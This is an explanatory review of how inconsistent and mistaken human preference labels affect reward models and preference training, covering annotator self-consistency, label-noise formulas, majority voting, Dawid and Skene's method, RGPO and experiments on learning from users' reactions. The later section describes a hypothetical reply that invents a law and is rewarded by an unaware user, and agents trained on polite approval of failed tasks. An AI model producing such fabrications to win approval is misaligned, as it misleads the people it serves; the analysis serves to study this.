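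The team used embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. On the 1-to-7 scale for Ines's replies, 15 points equals 0.9, roughly the difference between a 5 and a 6.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required (maximum 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
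| Inconsistency rate of the median person | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap, in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is "a routine feature" of how the typical annotator treats similar prompts, not a failing of a few careless people. They argue that many responses express no preference, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine annotators' judgements.

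The measure overstates inconsistency, because replies to similar prompts can deserve different scores. In PRISM, 65 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had the same reply to both prompts. In the other 71, the person scored two different replies to matching prompts, and one reply may have been better.

The figure for the median PRISM annotator is even less reliable. A robustness check in the appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, with no explanation of why the main analysis has only 683. Both the 56.4% median and the average gap of 23.7 points fit the larger set better. If only a fifth of the 683 pairs differ by 15 points or more, that fifth would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average to produce a mean of 23.7. PRISM asked people to score up to four models' replies to their opening message, so most pairs in the larger set are probably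 different replies to one prompt, and people were supposed to score those differently.

The PluriHarms results come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues thought that four of the pairs should get different ratings. In one of these, for example, one prompt is about how a school records and shares grades, and the other is about what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings differed in the direction the researchers had predicted.

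The other three pairs are a fairer test, because the team judged each pair to be the same request in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 29.2% differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the reworded version. A careful reader might find the first version more alarming, though, because it is about how to increase reactivity rapidly, while the second is about how to maximise power output.

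The threshold makes inconsistency look common. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences in the data. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, about a third of them will be larger than one standard deviation, however small that is. The size of the differences is therefore more informative than the share of pairs above the threshold.

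The strongest evidence of inconsistency is 44 cases in which the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored an ordinary answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper gives no count of identical repeats that got similar scores, so these cases show that people sometimes score the same text very differently, but not how often. Differences in the earlier conversation or the competing replies may also explain some of the gaps.

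Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, where the person formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. Another four looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but this is partly circular because the type of content was one of their sorting criteria.

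They also tested whether inconsistency changes the overall result. They divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. People who were more consistent by this measure, meaning they had a lower ratio, rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. But the ratio also rises when someone distinguishes mild prompts from serious ones and falls when she rates everything in a theme near the maximum, so it may reflect strictness as much as consistency.

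According to the paper, removing the less consistent people changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports 17 changed verdicts for panels of five drawn from the more consistent half, and 11 for panels from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts, and removing the less consistent half would change only about 11% of verdicts. Some of those might change with any new panel, because the majority on a close question depends on who is on the panel.

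### Four causes of disagreement

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement in different ways. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes causes in the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random from systematic variation. Four causes matter most for a developer deciding whether to buy more labels.

| Cause | When the same teacher judges again | Between teachers | What more labels do |
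|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Her answer sometimes changes at random | Random disagreement | Average the errors out |
| Unclear instructions | She usually repeats her answer | Disagreement follows how they read the task | Measure the mix of readings |
| Different values | She usually repeats her answer | Disagreement follows what they care about | Measure how opinion divides |
| Preferences formed when asked | Her answer varies with wording, order or mood | Teachers may all shift together | Average out random variation, but not the effect of a fixed wording |

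Slips are the only cause of inconsistency that more labels alone can correct. If three teachers are each right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Methods that estimate how reliable each teacher is can make better use of the same labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method.

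It is hard to tell from a label whether the annotator made a mistake. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read while they compared replies. They did not always finish both replies. But those who read less were no more likely to disagree with others, so skimming was not an obvious cause of disagreement in that dataset.

Unclear instructions need rewriting. If a developer asks which of Ines's replies is most helpful, one teacher may choose the message most likely to get the boiler repaired and another the one least likely to annoy the landlord. Each teacher will make the same choice again next week, so, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a repeat test will not reveal the problem. A thousand more labels would only show more precisely how many teachers read the question each way.

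Annotators sometimes disagree because the user's request is unclear. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found that the two replies were often based on different, reasonable interpretations of the request. It also traced disagreements to style, to refusals, and to errors that some annotators missed or minded less than others.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that when people want different things, their disagreement is information the developer should keep. In such cases, more labels help only if they come from more people, and even then they show how opinion divides, not whom the policy should please. Some users in Jin and colleagues' sample wanted full answers and others wanted short ones, and more labels would not reconcile them.

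When people form a preference only on being asked, collecting more labels helps in some ways but not others. If a person has no preference, more labels will eventually show a tie. If Ines picks reply A on three days out of four, she has a weak preference for A, and asking her more often will measure it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on such a preference. But in their reactor example, the first wording averaged 79.6 for harm and the second 64.7. Asking a thousand more people about the first wording would reproduce its effect, so the developer would have to vary the wording to find it.

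Even averages over several people can be unstable when replies are close. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for written and spoken replies, randomly split the people who rated the written ones into two groups. On average, the two groups gave the same reply the higher mean rating for only 54.3% of prompts, where chance would give 50%. Across the full dataset, the same reply won in writing and in speech for 53 of 100 prompts. This low agreement need not be an effect of the voice, since two groups of readers agreed hardly more often.

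To find out which causes apply, a developer can start by hiding repeated items among the ordinary ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each teacher's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per teacher. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are enough to identify a teacher who answers easy items at random, but they give only a rough estimate of a teacher's consistency. A teacher who gives the same answer 75% of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from 55% to 95% of the 20 repeats. Pooling the repeats from all the teachers gives a much better estimate for the group.

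If teachers make the same choices when they judge the same replies twice but still disagree with one another, the developer can rewrite the instructions to include examples and ask them to judge those replies again. Any disagreement that disappears probably came from the original instructions, and much of what remains likely reflects differences in what the teachers value.

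## Learning from inconsistent labels

A developer usually can't tell which labels are mistakes, so the reward model learns from those too. If the mistakes are random, they mostly shrink the difference in reward between replies without changing which reply scores higher. The developer can then collect more labels or work out which teachers are reliable, but some methods of removing mistakes also remove minority opinions.

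### What random flips do to the reward

In the Bradley–Terry model, a teacher prefers reply a to reply b with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the true gap in reward. Suppose that slips reverse a fraction ε of the labels at random. The data then show a as the winner either because the teacher preferred a and made no slip, or because she preferred b and a slip reversed her choice:

P = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

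A reward model that does not account for slips learns a gap of log[P / (1 − P)], the gap that would produce P if teachers made no slips. The table uses ε = 0.16, the error rate that 73% agreement between two teachers implies if slips cause all of their disagreement.

| True gap | Share of labels favouring the better reply | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 75.9% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 82.8% | 1.57 |
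| Unlimited | 84.0% | 1.66 |

No learned gap can exceed 1.66, because teachers get even the most obvious pair wrong 16% of the time. The better reply still wins most of its comparisons as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. A developer has to assume that it is, because a flip rate of 84% with every reward reversed would predict exactly the same labels. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which fits the same flip model, notes that the rate is identifiable only below one half.

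A reward model can still rank two replies in the wrong order when teachers never compare them directly. Suppose reply A is truly 4 points better than reply C, and teachers compare those two. Reply B is 3.5 points better than C, but the data link B and C only through reply E, which is 2 points better than C and 1.5 points worse than B. The reward model learns a gap of 1.57 between A and C. It learns gaps of 1.15 between E and C and 0.92 between B and E, which add up to 2.07 between B and C, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

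The smaller scale also affects the policy. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and a reference model that chooses two replies equally often, a true gap of 2 should lead the policy to choose the better reply 88% of the time. With the learned gap of 1.15, it does so only 76% of the time, as it would under a stronger penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would undo a uniform shrinkage but not the extra compression of large gaps.

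A developer who knows the flip rate ε can correct for it by fitting ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) instead of σ(Δ). Christiano and colleagues in effect did this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. If the rate is unknown, the developer can estimate it, but should use comparisons held back from training, because the materials paper found that estimates from the training data were too low.

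*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates teachers who mislabel close pairs more often than clear ones, which it describes as more realistic than random flips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies the amount of this kind of noise. Doubling the noise halves every gap, so teachers who got a pair right 90% of the time now get it right 75% of the time. There is no ceiling on the size of the gaps. Developers can find out which kind of error they have by including a few pairs with an obvious answer. Teachers who flip at random will get 16% of them wrong, while teachers who struggle only with close calls will get almost none wrong.

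Experiments with deliberately reversed labels confirm that reward models tolerate a fair amount of error. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. At the bottom of that range, a model that was originally 70% accurate would fall to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, corrupting a quarter of the labels at random lowered a reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 80.4%.

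Policies trained directly on flipped labels seem to degrade more. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small language model with DPO on about 20,000 comparisons, some with flipped labels, and tested it against the same model trained on the original labels. It won 45.9% of contests when 10% of labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. Giving the algorithm the true flip rate raised the second figure only to 40.0%. A reward model judged the contests, so they are indirect evidence about what people would prefer. Part of the difference from Shen and colleagues' results may come from their measure, accuracy, which reflects the order of two replies but not the size of the gap between them.

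### Paying for a majority vote

The most common remedy is to have three teachers label every pair and keep the majority's choice. If each teacher is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.84, this is 0.593 + 0.339 ≈ 0.931. Three votes cut the error rate from 16% to about 7% at three times the cost. Five votes would cut it to about 3%.

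For training, the money spent on three labels per pair could instead buy single labels for three times as many pairs. When two replies are close in quality, a majority label gives the reward model 2.25 times as much information about the difference as a single label. Three separate votes give three times as much, whether they are on one pair or three. The majority label is less informative because it is the same for a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote.

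The best way to spend a labeling budget can also depend on its size. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels at $1 each with weaker ones at 10 cents each on five classification tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best from $256 to $1,024, and buying only accurate labels worked best above $1,024.

Voting helps much less when teachers make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each teacher's errors come from a shared weakness, such as a liking for long replies, so all the teachers are wrong together on 8% of pairs. The other half are independent. A majority of three is then right 90% of the time, and adding more teachers cannot raise this above 92%. If the teachers share all their errors, the majority is right 84% of the time, the same as a single teacher.

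The agreement rate would mislead the developer here, because it rises as teachers share more of their errors and voting becomes less useful. Two teachers agree on 73% of pairs when their errors are independent, 85% when they share half of them and 100% when they share them all.

### Estimating who is reliable

A simple majority gives a careless teacher the same vote as a careful one. If one teacher is right on 95% of pairs and two others on 70%, with independent errors, the majority is right on about 89%, which is worse than the best teacher alone. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the teachers' accuracy together, without an answer key.

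1. *Guess the true labels.* The usual starting point is the majority vote, which is right on 89% of these pairs.
2. *Estimate each teacher's accuracy.* The careful teacher matches the guessed labels 89% of the time and the others 79% of the time. The weaker teachers look better than they are because their own votes helped to form the majority.
3. *Reweight the votes.* A teacher with estimated accuracy p gets a weight of log[p / (1 − p)], and the weights on each side give the probability that each reply is better. When the two weaker teachers outvote the careful one, the method now gives them only a 64% chance of being right.
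4. *Repeat steps 2 and 3.* An uncertain label now counts partly for one reply and partly for the other. After two repeats, the careful teacher's vote slightly outweighs the other two combined. With enough pairs, the estimates settle at 95%, 70% and 70%.

The final labels always match the careful teacher's, so they are right on 95% of pairs. The full method keeps a *confusion matrix* for each teacher, which is a table of how often she gives each answer for each true answer. It can therefore correct for a teacher who is generally accurate but calls too many pairs a tie.

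Estimating each annotator's pattern of errors, rather than a single score, can help recover the true labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting did. A simpler method, which gave each annotator a single score that rose whenever they agreed with the consensus, barely beat majority voting, because the scores of experts and mediocre annotators both rose to the maximum. Dawid and Skene's advantage was partly due to the deliberately wrong annotators included in the simulation, and without them it was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

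The method assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, as *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) sets out. Real teachers fit this assumption less well than simulated ones. If the two weaker teachers both favour long replies, they will often agree, and the method can wrongly treat that agreement as accuracy.

With one label per pair, the developer can check teachers only against the reward model or policy itself. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu reduce the weight of labels that the policy confidently contradicts. They also prove that, if a flip were as likely as a correct label, any such method would misjudge whether a given label had flipped with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^Δ), even if the true gap Δ were known. That minimum is 12% for a gap of 2 and 27% for a gap of 1.

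In the language-model test, the method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. Even so, the resulting policies won 53% to 55% of comparisons with the DPO model trained on the original labels. They also won 52.8% when no labels had been flipped, so much of the method's advantage may not come from repairing the artificial flips.

### Reliability-guided preference optimisation

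In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), which applies Dawid and Skene's method to training a language model. RGPO treats each vote as a choice of reply A, reply B or a tie, and assumes that every pair of replies has a hidden true answer. After estimating the confusion matrices, it takes the most probable answer as the label and discards pairs labelled as ties. Each annotator's reliability, q, is the average of her accuracies on the three possible true answers.

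RGPO then decides how strongly to train on each remaining pair. It sets tie votes aside and calculates P, the share of the total reliability that belongs to annotators who chose A. The consistency of the vote is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The DPO loss for the pair is multiplied by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a constant that Huang and colleagues normally set to 1. With four equally reliable annotators, this formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and a 3–1 pair a weight of 0.59, so the contested pair still has considerable influence.

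Huang and colleagues used two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with about four votes each, from a pool of 227 annotators. The part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 pairs but does not identify its annotators, so they treated everyone in the same position in the list of votes as one person. The "reliability scores" for that dataset may therefore describe a mixture of people.

The experiments tested RGPO with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The baselines counted every annotator's vote equally. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2.

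| Data and algorithm | Llama 3 8B, equal votes | Llama 3 8B, RGPO | Qwen2.5 7B, equal votes | Qwen2.5 7B, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | – | 49.1% | – |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
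| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

RGPO improved the score in every row. Across this measure, the unadjusted win rate and a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, it improved 32 of 36 results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. The largest gains came where ordinary training had gone badly. On HelpSteer2, every preference-trained version of Qwen, with or without RGPO, scored below the model with no preference training.

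It is less clear that better estimates of reliability caused the gains. RGPO classed 29.0% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% under equal voting, so it trained on about 19% fewer pairs. Dropping the most contested pairs alone might have helped as much, but Huang and colleagues did not test that. They did drop the 4% of votes that annotators had marked as guesses or not confident, which raised DPO's score from 35.6% to 36.1%. They also credit RGPO with more efficient training, but the smaller dataset alone would account for the roughly 19% drop in time per pass.

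With DPO on Llama, most of the gain remained without the weighting (37.5%), but almost none remained without estimating labels and reliability (35.8%). Using s directly as the weight, which gives pairs with a 3–1 split almost no influence, scored 35.5%, no better than ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this to weights too small for effective training, but contested pairs may also contain useful information. The score varied from 36.1% to 39.1% depending on λ, a range as large as the gain, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

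### Three teachers at Meta

Nie and colleagues tested whether disagreement among annotators makes a reward model worse. They sampled pairs of replies from real conversations with Meta's AI characters and had three annotators independently choose the more engaging reply in each pair. They built three training sets from these votes. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second contained every vote, including contradictory ones, and the third contained every pair once, with the label of one randomly chosen annotator.

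The team trained two reward models on each set, a *pointwise* one that scores one reply at a time and a *pairwise* one that compares two. They tested both models on held-out data in two ways, once with a randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair and once with only the pairs on which all annotators agreed.

| Training labels | Pointwise, random-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, random-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
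|---|---|---|---|---|
| None from this experiment | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All votes | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random vote per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The baseline does much better than guessing, so it had presumably already learned from other data. On unanimous pairs, training raised the pointwise model's accuracy by about four points, and the choice of labels made almost no difference. Three votes per pair gave no better result than one. But the pointwise model's improvement hardly showed on the random-label test, and less than half of the pairwise model's did.

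Noisy labels can be used for training because the reward model learns patterns from many pairs. If some annotators mistakenly prefer a dull reply, others will prefer the livelier one in similar conversations, and the random mistakes partly cancel. In a test, however, each label decides whether one prediction counts as right, so a correct prediction is counted as an error when the annotator mislabeled the pair.

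The earlier formula applies here too. If slips reverse a fraction ε of the test labels and the reward model's true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

At a label error rate of ε = 0.16, a perfect reward model scores 84%, and a true improvement of four points appears as 2.7 on average. A larger test set makes the measurement more precise but does not change that average. To detect the improvement as reliably as with clean labels, the developer would need roughly twice as many test pairs.

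Independent labeling mistakes alone would have left more than half of the improvement, yet two of the three pointwise models showed none in the random-label test. Chance may explain the rest of the loss. Nie and colleagues report neither the number of test pairs nor a margin of error, and with 1,000 pairs each score could easily be off by two or three points. The small differences between training sets are just as uncertain, so the experiment supports the conclusion that the three sets don't differ greatly, but not a ranking of them.

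Nie and colleagues recommend evaluating on labels that annotators agree on, which makes sense for detecting progress. But unanimous pairs are also easier, as the baseline's eight-point advantage on them suggests. A developer who tests only on those pairs learns little about how the reward model handles requests people disagree about. They also caution that their annotators judged engagement, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement in training as well.

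### Is a dissenting vote an error?

The calculations so far have treated the outvoted teacher as more likely to be wrong. That is reasonable if she has misread a reply or missed a false statement, but if she likes firmer letters than her colleagues do, it treats her preference as a probable mistake.

Suppose 80% of teachers prefer a friendly message to Ines's landlord and 20% prefer a firm one, and none of them makes mistakes. A reward model trained on individual votes learns a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the developer instead trains it on the majority of three votes, the friendly message wins 89.6% of the time and the learned gap grows to 2.15, which exaggerates how widely people share the majority's taste. Dawid and Skene's method can exaggerate this further because it gives a negative weight to a teacher who disagrees with the estimated answer more than half of the time. Her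 vote for the firm message then counts as evidence for the friendly one.

Several papers object to this treatment of dissent. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several views are valid, the developer's method of combining them determines which ones reach the learning system. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, calls majority voting a "primary site of demographic discrimination" and argues that pursuing high agreement scores encourages developers to remove people who think differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that datasets should keep each annotator's labels and that reward models should represent a range of preferences instead of a single score.

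Huang and colleagues say that their hidden true preference is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. Their method still trains less on pairs on which reliable annotators disagree, and it defines reliability by agreement with the estimated answer. In their examples, contested pairs tend to involve creative writing or personal advice, where tastes are most likely to differ.

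The evidence for keeping dissenting labels is also limited. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied social media posts that three annotators had labelled for hate speech. It suggests that majority labels make models overconfident on the posts that people disagree about, and hypothesizes that reward models may have the same fault. Keeping every dissenting vote also keeps any misreadings, and the paper concedes that a 2–1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post.

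Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a teacher gives the same answer when asked again. This can separate a stable minority view from a guess, which measuring agreement with other people cannot do. In their data, demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the variation in people's consistency. Filtering for self-consistency may therefore be less likely than filtering for agreement to exclude a particular group, although they found it would change the average judgement of harm. They leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

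Minority votes kept in the data may still not affect the policy's replies. With the gap of 1.39 from individual votes, a policy under a KL penalty of strength 1 would write the friendly message 80% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, it would do so almost always, even though some teachers wanted a firm one. To write firm messages for users who prefer them, the policy needs a persona or an earlier message that indicates which kind of user it is writing for.

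Conflicting votes did no measurable harm in the three-teacher experiment, so developers have little reason to remove them before training on something as subjective as engagement. They have better grounds for overruling a dissenting teacher on factual questions, ideally by checking the fact instead of counting votes. In either case, storing each vote with an anonymous number for the teacher takes almost no extra effort and lets developers change how they handle disagreement later, which they can't do if the dataset records only the winning reply.

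## When human approval does not track success

Voting and reliability weights work only if most teachers, or the most reliable ones, are right. But teachers can agree with one another, and repeat their scores when asked again, while approving of replies that fail. They may thank the model out of politeness, be unable to tell whether it succeeded, or enjoy being agreed with, and adding more teachers of the same kind will produce the same scores.

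Suppose the policy offers Ines a fifth reply, E, a short, friendly message telling her landlord that the law gives him 14 days to repair a boiler. Suppose also that no such law exists. Ines doesn't know this, and the claim strengthens her case, so she gives E a 7, while a housing lawyer would give it a 2.

| Reply | Ines's score | Advantage | Lawyer's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, friendly | 6 | +1.4 | 6 | +2.4 |
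| B: threatens to withhold rent | 2 | −2.6 | 2 | −1.6 |
| C: friendly, too long | 5 | +0.4 | 5 | +1.4 |
| D: omits how long the boiler has been broken | 3 | −1.6 | 3 | −0.6 |
| E: short, friendly, invents a law | 7 | +2.4 | 2 | −1.6 |

With Ines's scores, the update encourages E, the reply with the invented law, more than any other reply. A hundred other tenants would probably overrate E in the same way, so averaging their scores would not correct the error.

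Undeserved approval does most harm when the model is weak. Let a be the share of tasks on which the model succeeds, u the share of successes that users approve of, and v the share of failures that they approve of anyway. The share of approved attempts that are really failures is

(1 − a)v / [au + (1 − a)v]

Suppose users approve of 60% of successes and 10% of failures. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, 4% of the approved attempts are failures. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 60% of them are, even though users' approval rates haven't changed. A model that learns by repeating what users approved of is therefore most at risk of learning from failures at the start, and any later drop in its success rate also makes its training data worse.

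### Learning overnight from users' reactions

Kongsilp tested what happens when a model learns from users' reactions for weeks. The model, Qwen3 0.6B, is small enough to run on a phone, and its first task was shopping in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model receives a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and has 15 steps to search, browse and buy. WebShop scores the purchase from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the request, and Kongsilp counts a score below 0.5 as a failure.

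Each day follows the same cycle:

1. The model attempts 30 requests, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons. After a rejection the model usually gets one retry. If the judge accepts the retry, it becomes a lesson, and also forms a preference pair with the failed attempt.
3. Overnight, supervised training makes the accepted attempts more probable, and DPO trains on the preference pairs. The model also goes over its 150 most recent training examples again.
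4. In the morning, the model takes an exam of 50 requests that it never trains on.

The first experiment compared five judges, with five 14-day runs for each. The user reacted plainly to the result and called a purchase perfect only if it was. Scores are out of 100.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | WebShop's own score | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict | The user's reaction, never misread | 41.6 |
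| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| None | No training | 14.2 |

The two self-judging versions learned quickly and then got worse. On day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, and every run scored lower by day 14. In a year-long test, five runs that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a run with the oracle ended at 61. Changing the design of the trained part of the model did not stop the decline.

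These scores mostly measure whether the model finishes a purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam requests. After 14 days with the oracle, it bought something on 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had almost stopped buying. A subtler skill might not appear or disappear so suddenly.

### Polite reactions to failed purchases

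To replace self-judging, Kongsilp trained a second small model to classify users' reactions and kept it fixed during each run. This *reaction reader* receives the request, what the user did next and what the user said, but not what the shopping model bought. It labels the reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear, and the shopping model learns nothing from unclear reactions. With the plain user, version 1 of the reader averaged 39.7 on day 14, compared with 62.0 for the oracle and 16.1 for self-judging.

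The next experiment used a more realistic user. If the model bought nothing, this user gave up half of the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote the user's messages in a randomly chosen personality, such as chatty, blunt or very polite. Version 2 of the reader had learned from a larger model's labels for a wide range of reactions.

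Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night. In the loafers example, the model bought nothing and the user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The reader classified this as full approval, with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a lesson. One to three such lessons were enough to bring each of the three runs down to an exam score of 3 or below, and none recovered. Failed attempts made up 96% to 100% of what the collapsed runs learned from. The other two runs reached exam scores of 55 and 57.

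Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which rules out thanks for the effort, sarcasm, settling for something and moving on without comment. If it is, version 3 then classifies the verdict as good or bad. Kongsilp ran both versions on the same 2,622 reactions from the previous experiment. Version 2 misclassified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 1.0% for version 3. However, version 3 also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances compared with 70% for version 2.

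The drop to 1.0% does not come from an independent test, because Kongsilp built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and the labelling instructions for its training data included an example almost identical to the loafers message. The result shows that a small model can learn to recognise a known kind of politeness. New kinds may be harder, since even the larger model that supplied the labels classified as approval about half of the politely unhappy messages it had written itself.

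With version 3, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, when the oracle still scored 62. Failed attempts made up at most 10% of their lessons, so misread politeness does not obviously explain the decline.

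A shortage of lessons might be the cause. The strict reader accepted about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the oracle, and the model learned from only 10% to 13% of its own good attempts. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone is the cause, because runs with version 1 had even fewer lessons and held their gains until day 14. But the runs with version 3 also held their gains until day 14, and no run with version 1 continued past that day. At two lessons a day, the same lesson stays among the 150 repeated examples for about three weeks, so the model may have trained too often on too few purchases. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the oracle to two lessons a day.

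### Customers who cannot see the result

Even a perfect reading of a user's reactions would not show whether the agent had succeeded if the user did not know what had happened. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent changes flight bookings, shop orders or phone plans. The benchmark checks the final state of a database, but the customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation.

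Before any training, version 3 of the reader judged how 292 conversations with three sizes of Qwen3 had ended. It found approval in 34, but 20 of those had failed. Customers approved of 50% of successes and 6% of failures in retail, but 6% of successes and 30% of failures in airline bookings. Some airline tasks succeed only if the agent refuses the request, which may be why customers rarely approved of successes there. The 6% figure for airline successes probably comes from a single conversation, because the models solved only about 16 airline tasks.

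Kongsilp then trained models of two sizes for 30 days, with three runs for each combination of model and judge. The agent practised on airline and retail tasks but never on telecom. The table shows the percentage of exam tasks it completed before and after training.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks | Lessons that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, oracle | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 23 → 13 | 100% |
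| 1.7B, reaction reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 23 → 4 | 20% |
| 0.6B, oracle | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 21 → 13 | 100% |
| 0.6B, reaction reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 21 → 15 | 20% |

The reader understood the customers correctly, but in four fifths of the conversations the reader accepted, the customer approved of the result even though the agent had failed. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent did not complete the task, and the customer called the result perfect and left.

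False approval explains only part of the larger model's fall from 23% to 4%. The model still fell to 13% when every lesson was correct, and with three runs each, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The smaller model did slightly better with the reader than with the oracle. The harm is clearest on airline tasks, where all three of the larger model's oracle runs ended at 35% and its runs with the reader ended at 6%, 0% and 0%.

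The oracle's lessons may have hurt the models because about three quarters came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often. Kongsilp suspects that this narrowed what the models could do, but did not test a more balanced mixture. Kongsilp also did not include a run without training, so each fall is only relative to the model's own score on its first exam.

### How far the nightly experiments apply

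The main figure in Kongsilp's paper is a rank correlation of −0.81, across 97 WebShop runs, between the share of failed attempts among a run's lessons and its exam score on day 14. The correlation is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges, because once a model has stopped buying, every new attempt fails, so any lesson it accepts is a bad one. Without the oracle's runs, which had no failed lessons and almost identical scores, the correlation is −0.61.

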